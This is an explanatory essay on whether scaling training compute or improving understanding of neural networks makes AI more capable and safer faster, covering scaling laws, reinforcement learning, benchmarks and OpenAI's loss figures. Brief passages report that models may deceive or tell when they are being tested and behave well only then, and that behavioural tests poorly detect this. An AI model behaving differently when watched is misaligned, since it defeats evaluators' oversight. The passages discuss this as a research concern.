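# Scaling compute or improving understanding: which makes AI safer and more capable faster

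## What counts as scaling, as understanding, and as faster

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that learn to predict text and, with further training, to hold conversations, write software and carry out research tasks. Each runs on a neural network, a structure of adjustable numbers, or weights, that no programmer sets by hand. Developers have two broad ways to improve these models. They can train them with more computing power, which the field calls scaling, or they can learn more about how networks work and apply that knowledge. Either approach might make AI more capable, safer or both. Researchers disagree about which does so faster, partly because "scaling", "understanding", "safer" and "faster" each have several meanings, and an answer that is right for one meaning can be wrong for another.

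### How developers build a language model

Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are noise. In the training loop described in *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula scores how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the real text more likely. This loop repeats over a very large corpus in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Developers can increase it by enlarging the network, which requires more operations per token, or by training on more text.

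The score in that loop is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.46, is the model's loss on the sentence. If the model had given "chocolate" 0.5, the loss would have been 1.23. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero on ordinary text, because the preceding words never fully determine the next one. Papers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

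Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or an automatic check grades them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts and changing the weights both take compute. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to files and tools) lets it apply that knowledge.

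A trained model uses computing power, called inference compute, each time it answers. It uses more when it writes out a chain of thought, or readable reasoning, before it replies. A user can therefore often get a better answer by having the model use more inference compute, without changing the model's weights.

So a company can "scale" at three different points, but most of the argument concerns training compute. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a given amount of training compute can achieve what twice as much did before. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. A company whose effective compute rises tenfold may have bought far fewer than ten times as many chips.

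### Three measures of capability

Loss is the most direct measure of what pretraining achieves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a shared measure for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models alongside the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. However, predicting tokens is not the same as finishing a task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that loss leaves out everything after pretraining, and that scores aren't directly comparable between companies that split text into tokens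 differently. The first fault is a large one, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart despite being almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's gains in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks at finished models instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and good models eventually max out any single one. The research group Epoch AI therefore stitches 41 of them into one scale, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. It borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils sit different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

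1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

which comes to 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope governs how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI gives the case of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: a model at 150 would score 59% on the one with the shallow slope and 72% on the steeper one. The units are a convention, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is thus the distance between those two models, and "10% more capable" has no meaning on the scale. Epoch AI feeds in no data about compute or release dates, so one can plot ECI against either without arguing in a circle.

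The third measure, the time horizon, uses human working time as its unit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which for GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

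This number describes how difficult a task is, but people often misread it as the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter than the human's. It is also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The measure is still useful for tracking the trend across many models, which was METR's purpose. But measurement gets harder as models improve, and *AI R&D-relevant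 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is also true of the capabilities that matter for AI research.

### Know-how, interpretability and theory

Knowledge about neural networks comes in more than one kind, and people who say that "better methods" drive progress often run them together.

Engineering know-how is knowing that a recipe works. A team may try forty training mixtures of code and prose and keep the one with the lowest loss without knowing why it did best. Much of practice is still like this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that developers train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in the daily work.

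Interpretability is the study of what a particular trained model computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* why this has to be studied: people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that researchers can see every weight and every intermediate result but don't know what the numbers mean. In one small success, researchers can watch a model work out the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept) activates one for Texas, which then helps to produce "Austin".

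Theory is the study of why networks in general learn as they do. Simon and colleagues want falsifiable laws that predict coarse quantities, such as a network's final performance. They hope theory will become the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology.

If understanding means knowing why a network behaves as it does well enough to predict or change its behaviour, then only interpretability and theory count, not know-how. This distinction affects how progress is attributed, because a company can double its effective compute by trial and error alone, and that gain should not be credited to understanding.

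All of this differs from behavioural testing, in which evaluators give a model inputs and grade its outputs. Know-how depends on such tests to identify the best option. Interpretability adds evidence from the steps between input and output, and theory makes predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet. The difference matters most when a model might deceive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares behavioural tests for deceit to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He grants that the answer may hold some information but calls the method very obviously unreliable.

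Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. Nanda recalls an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, and the researchers appeared to have found and rewritten a stored fact. Later work showed that if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The edit had probably overridden the old fact without removing it. An explanation can fit every result so far and still be wrong about the next one, which is a good reason for the definition to require prediction.

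### Four questions, and three senses of "safer"

With two routes and two outcomes, the comparison splits into four questions, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

- Does scale bring capability? Here one can set benchmark scores against compute.
- Does scale bring safety? One would compare large and small models from similar training, and look at how they misbehave and how easily people can oversee them.
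- Does understanding bring capability? The evidence would be cases where an explanation, rather than a lucky trial, led to a better model.
- Does understanding bring safety? The evidence would be faults that someone found or repaired by looking inside, and that ordinary testing had missed.

A person can consistently answer yes to the first and last questions and no to the other two. In many quarrels between "scalers" and their critics, the two sides may be answering different questions.

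"Safer" can also mean several things. A model can behave well in tests, it can behave well in use, and its developers can be able to show that it will behave well. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well in tests but not in use, and Wiblin notes that models are getting better at telling. A model might also serve millions of people harmlessly for years even though nobody could have given good grounds beforehand for expecting it to. Interpretability researchers aim mainly to provide such grounds, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) promises "greater assurance over AI system behavior". Nanda expects interpretability to detect deception with middling reliability, considers that well worth having, and thinks no field of safety research should promise certainty.

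### Two imaginary laboratories

Imagine two laboratories that start with the same model and data, equally good staff, and a year to work. The first receives ten times the computing power. The second receives no new chips, but it gets a perfect explanation of how its current model works.

The first laboratory can run its existing recipe with ten times the operations, without any new ideas. A scaling law, which is a formula that researchers fit to earlier training runs, gives a rough forecast of the loss. The laboratory could also use the chips for post-training, longer chains of thought, or hundreds of small experiments. The experiments would produce know-how that increases its effective compute further. By December it very probably has a more capable model, and it can also run more safety tests. It is unclear whether the new model behaves better than the old one, and the laboratory's researchers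 can't explain it any better.

The first problem with the second laboratory is the word "perfect". Every laboratory already has a complete account of its model in one sense, since it can print out all the weights, but the printout doesn't explain anything. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theory, remarking that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. A useful account has to be short enough for people to work with and accurate enough to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

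If the laboratory had such an account, it could look for a disposition to deceive, find the prompts that defeat its safeguards, and repair both. Its present model would quickly become safer, in the sense that there would be good grounds for trusting it. Gains in capability are harder to predict. Amodei, who is enthusiastic about this research, imagines knowing every concept and mechanism in a model and then asks, "So what?", because a gap remains between abstract knowledge and practical value. The staff might spot where the model reasons badly and correct it, or remove wasted computation. But the account describes only one finished network, so they would need a new account when they trained a successor. They could reuse only the theory, meaning whatever part of the old account was true of networks in general.

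A laboratory that scales compute can state its progress in FLOP, loss or ECI points, but one that works on understanding has no comparable scale. Counting features doesn't supply one, because nobody knows the total. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. Capability gains from the two approaches can be partly compared by asking how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement as a given insight. Safety gains can't be compared this way, because no quantity of FLOP equals a given amount of justified trust. For safety, "faster" can then only refer to dates: whether people learn to explain models of a given strength before or after developers build them. Barez and colleagues call the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it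 the interpretability gap, and on this reading the question is whether that gap is growing.

### Two starting intuitions

The classic case for scale is a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurs over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, but progress stalls and a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes it. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern followed in Go some 20 years later, and also appeared in speech recognition and computer vision. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton favours search and learning, the two general methods that can use any amount of it. He warns that building in knowledge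 competes with using more computation, since "time spent on one is time not spent on the other". His argument is about the knowledge of subjects such as chess or speech that people put into a system, not knowledge about the trained network itself, and the essay does not discuss safety.

The opposing intuition is that people should understand a system before they scale it up. Amodei provides much of the reasoning for this view, though he does not call for scaling to stop. He argues that programmers specify what ordinary software does, whereas developers grow a language model more than they build it, so they cannot meaningfully predict or rule out harmful behaviour that no one intended. Scaling makes the model more powerful without fixing this problem. Amodei therefore wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity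 to be totally ignorant of how they work". The history of engineering only partly supports this view. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before a developed aerodynamics, and that the working machines prompted the theory. But part of the worry about AI is that a model might hide its faults from inspectors, which a steam engine could not do.

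## Scaling laws: how returns to training compute diminish

A laboratory can use a scaling law to forecast some of the effects of training with ten times as much compute before it pays for the run. In every such formula, each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Whether these diminishing returns are a problem depends on what one wants from the model.

### Two formulas for loss

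Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the field's usual word for weights) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With the best choice of model size for each budget, the loss L followed a power law in training compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a fitted constant with no deeper meaning, since its value depends on how one splits text into tokens. The exponent determines how fast loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so loss falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%, a smaller absolute drop. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found no departure from this trend over eight orders of magnitude, but they noted that it must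 flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the formula a floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the floor that even an ideal predictor could not get below.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a network of limited size.
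- B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The team's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is approximately C = 6ND. With C fixed, a developer has to trade a larger network against more text. At the best balance between them, increasing C shrinks both penalties at the same rate. The reducible loss (everything above E) then falls as C to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.155 with these exponents. Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.155, or 70%, of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute.

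The formula had an immediate practical use. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had used the same amount of compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gain came from a tested general law about how networks learn rather than from extra compute, which makes scaling laws themselves a small piece of theory.

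*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement between the two teams to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model, and most of their models were small. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they arrived at nearly the same advice as Kaplan's team. The same two factors, together with the Kaplan team's omission of a floor on loss, account for the gap between the two teams' exponents for loss.

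### How firm the numbers are

The published Chinchilla values contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a chart in the original paper, then fitted the same formula again. The original fit described the points badly. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding b to 0.28 in the printed paper added further error.

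The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They make the returns look somewhat better. The exponent on compute rises to 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times as much compute, rather than 90 times. The old values also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on 20, and the new values remove this discrepancy.

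For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the irreducible floor and the two penalties contribute about 0.08 each. Because the floor makes up most of the loss, ten times the compute would cut the penalties by a third but lower the total by under 3%, to 1.92. Kaplan's formula would have predicted an 11% drop. The same runs can therefore show a flattening curve on a plot of total loss and steady progress on a plot of reducible loss. The floor is also not known precisely. The original and corrected estimates of E differ by 0.12, which is most of Chinchilla's estimated 0.16 of reducible loss.

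Researchers have stronger evidence that scaling curves follow power laws than they have for any particular forecast. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared power laws with exponential curves, and in nearly every case the power laws had squared errors 5 to 100 times smaller. Networks that learned to predict random walks gave power laws about as clean as networks that learned language, so the shape is not peculiar to human text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data that used less compute, then used it to predict the loss of runs with 50 times the compute. The formula fits the full dataset well, but it predicted these larger runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The *International AI Safety Report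 2026* describes scaling laws as empirical regularities that may break down beyond current experience.

### From smaller errors to longer tasks

The same report cautions that these laws predict technical measures and are a poor guide to value to users. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model had improved about as much as the laws implied. Depending on how lower loss translates into finished tasks, returns that seem to diminish when measured by loss can seem to grow when measured by tasks.

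On an ordinary benchmark, scores rise with training compute along an S-shaped curve. Extra compute improves the score only a little for a model that fails nearly every question, a great deal for one in the middle, and little again for one near the top. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits curves of this shape to estimate how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute.

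Long tasks behave differently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this to one half gives the length H that the model completes half the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 steps. At 99.5% it completes 138, and at 99.9% it completes 693. The gain from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it halves the error rate. Halving a small error rate always roughly doubles H, the length of task the model can do.

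*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that when errors are small, the error rate on a task is roughly proportional to the reducible loss per token. Halving the errors, which doubles the chain of steps a model can complete, therefore requires halving the reducible loss. That takes about 90 times the training compute with the original Chinchilla exponents, or 49 times with the corrected ones. Ten times the compute would lengthen the chain by only 40 to 50%. Returns on this measure do not run out, because every doubling takes the same multiple of compute, but that multiple is large. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every seven months. If fewer errors per step from pretraining were the only cause, pretraining compute would have to grow 50- to 90-fold every seven months, far faster than any developer has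 increased it. Other things must have contributed, such as post-training, better methods and longer reasoning.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave in practice, using a task so simple that planning and knowledge could not be the obstacle. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

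All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy, it would have lasted until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew. However, the team tested at most four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law to the results.

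Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A language model learns to continue text in the manner of what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but greater size did not reduce this effect. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

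Errors are therefore not independent, which makes the formula too optimistic for models that answer immediately. The formula also assumes that errors stay uncorrected, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose a programmer's tests catch nine in ten of a model's mistakes and the model then repairs them. An error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the chain that the model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no better. Real work often allows such repairs, but the running-sum task did not score them.

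Reasoning made a larger difference than size. The researchers measured the longest list of numbers that each model could sum in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly failed beyond about six additions. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 passed 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Adding numbers is much simpler than running a software project, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real ones. Still, much of the gain in these results came from compute that developers use after pretraining.

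### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it took less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) is the best-known estimate of how much such increases improve performance. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. On the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

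Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought, which takes more compute for every answer. He also thinks the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little effect on total training compute is nearly over. When reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in it adds 9% to the total. Once it equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

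Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the framing is useful but rightly objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold ranges from the spacing. Ord also compares o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, but successive products may differ in their pretrained model, training problems and methods as well as in compute, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of compute. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is best read as a rough description of one company's models on a few tests.

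A controlled experiment gives a clearer picture. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held the starting model and the problems fixed, changed one part of the recipe at a time, and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

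R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, not the Chinchilla constant from earlier. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice M and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that, more compute barely raises the pass rate for that model on those problems.

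But the ceiling depends on the training recipe and the starting model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and some recipes that looked best on small budgets lost to others on large ones. A larger starting model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A company that gains little more from scaling either pretraining or reinforcement learning can therefore make further progress by scaling the other or finding a better recipe. The curves were also useful for forecasting. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run using their combined recipe, ScaleRL, and it closely matched the run's progress up to 100,000.

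An S-curve plotted against the logarithm of compute looks straight through its middle, so Ord's steady slope and ScaleRL's ceiling are compatible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line and an S-curve both fit RL training runs very well, because the plateau appears only at more compute than most budgets allow. Forecasts held up to about twice the compute in mathematics and were less steady for coding and planning. Nobody outside the companies can tell from such data how close the best models are to a ceiling.

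### Buying the same result at inference

A developer can also leave the model as it is and let it think for longer or try many times. Drawing on two earlier estimates, one from board games and the other by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that increasing inference compute about 1,000-fold can replace a 100-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, for each factor of ten that a developer saves in training, every answer uses roughly 30 times as much compute.

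Whether this trade saves money depends on how many answers are needed. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model and another $1 billion on running it would save $900 million by training with a tenth of the compute, but its running costs would rise to $30 billion. For a laboratory that wants the answer to one hard mathematical problem, paying 30 times more for that answer is far cheaper than a new training run. Fogelson and colleagues note, however, that gains from inference tend to level off, and that time horizons so far show sharply diminishing returns to it.

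Ord sees this as a reason to expect the cost of using AI to keep rising. Epoch AI responds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Both can be right, because the cost of last year's performance may fall sharply while the cost of the best available performance rises.

### Whether returns are running out

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) bases its pessimistic case on scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam used to test Chinchilla. On its fitted curve, each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points for the largest models. But the curve levels off at about 95%, and scores cannot exceed 100%. Gains on any fixed exam shrink as models approach the maximum score, whether or not they are still improving at other tasks.

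In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and points to small recent models that beat much larger old ones. Her examples don't contradict scaling laws, because a scaling law describes one training recipe at different sizes, and data and methods improved between the older and newer models. But they do weaken the case for using size or compute as a measure of capability.

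Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make a third version of the case in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a "meek" developer, whose spending never grows, with a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods. They argue that the meek model's loss eventually approaches the frontier model's, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of a shrinking reducible loss.

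In a simplified example, better chips and methods give both developers ten times the effective compute each period, and the frontier developer also multiplies its spending by ten. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, reducible loss then falls each period to 70% of its previous value for the meek developer and to 49% for the frontier developer. The last column assumes, as above, that the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its reducible loss.

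| Periods | Meek developer's reducible loss | Frontier developer's reducible loss | Gap in loss | Frontier task length, as a multiple of the meek developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 17 |

The gap in loss widens, peaks and closes, as Gundlach and colleagues predict, but over the same periods the frontier developer's lead in task length keeps growing. A year later the same group, writing as Fogelson and colleagues, revised its argument around this difference. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score. On a measure without one, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The same data can give both a time horizon,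 which has no upper limit, and a success rate on tasks of one fixed length, which has one. Chess engines may keep getting stronger with more compute, but an engine on a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger one.

The choice of measure also affects safety. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the share of tests on which a model misbehaves can fall towards zero while the expected harm rises, if each lapse by a more capable model does more damage. Their result on convergence also doesn't establish how soon it will happen. Frontier developers may keep their best methods secret, which would slow the others down. The table's early rows also suggest that a lead can grow for a long time before it eventually vanishes, as it must.

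## What frontier models from 2022 to 2026 show about returns to scale

Most of the evidence behind scaling laws comes from models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Companies publish little about frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. For about a year from late 2024, many outside observers believed that giving these models more pretraining compute had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

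### The supposed wall

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that it was reliably better at writing code. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to train on.

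OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and one of OpenAI's small reasoning models beat it on mathematics and science tests. When GPT-5 followed in August, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between generations of GPT. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI could gain more by spending its limited time and chips on post-training. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research, but with big computers.

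People who said scaling had hit a wall could mean that loss had stopped falling, that it was still falling but users no longer noticed the improvement, or only that other uses of the same chips gave better returns. Outsiders had no good way to tell which was true, because the leading companies kept their loss figures secret.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki ended some of that secrecy in November 2026 with a post giving the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. The values below come from a German account of the post, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The third column converts each loss L into e^−L, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (a geometric mean).

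| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable chain of thought, from which reasoning models grew |
| Current models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

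The changes look small compared with the new abilities that came with them. Pachocki recounts that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more abilities that change the field between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes one half, but does not know which ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted the earlier ones either.

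Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. Getting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on it. Still, 13 models is a small sample. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that loss has been falling between four and ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how the trend is fitted.

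Progress during the slower period was also uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is roughly the total decline that a rate of 0.022 a year gives for the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 then scored much like GPT-4, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI more than a year later.

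GPT-4.5 therefore undermines the most literal version of the wall, because OpenAI built a larger model and its loss fell, as a scaling law would predict. People were disappointed by what users got for the price. A flat curve can also mean that a company made few new attempts at pretraining. If OpenAI built several of its products on the same pretrained model, or on similar ones, their losses would have been similar however well scaling worked. Raschka reads the new data as confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. That is plainly right for 2026, but for 2023 to 2025 the curve supports only the weaker claim that pretraining could still improve and that OpenAI mostly improved its models in other ways.

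### Why loss began to fall faster

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but gives two reasons it could be. OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of code held out from training.

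A new tokenizer can change a model's loss per token even if the model predicts text as well as before. Suppose a file contains 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 273. If a larger vocabulary splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 273, but its loss per token rises to 1.01. Without a correction, this change would make the later models look worse than they are. It could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, making the curve look too flat before 2026. It would not cause the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in a way that lowered the score.

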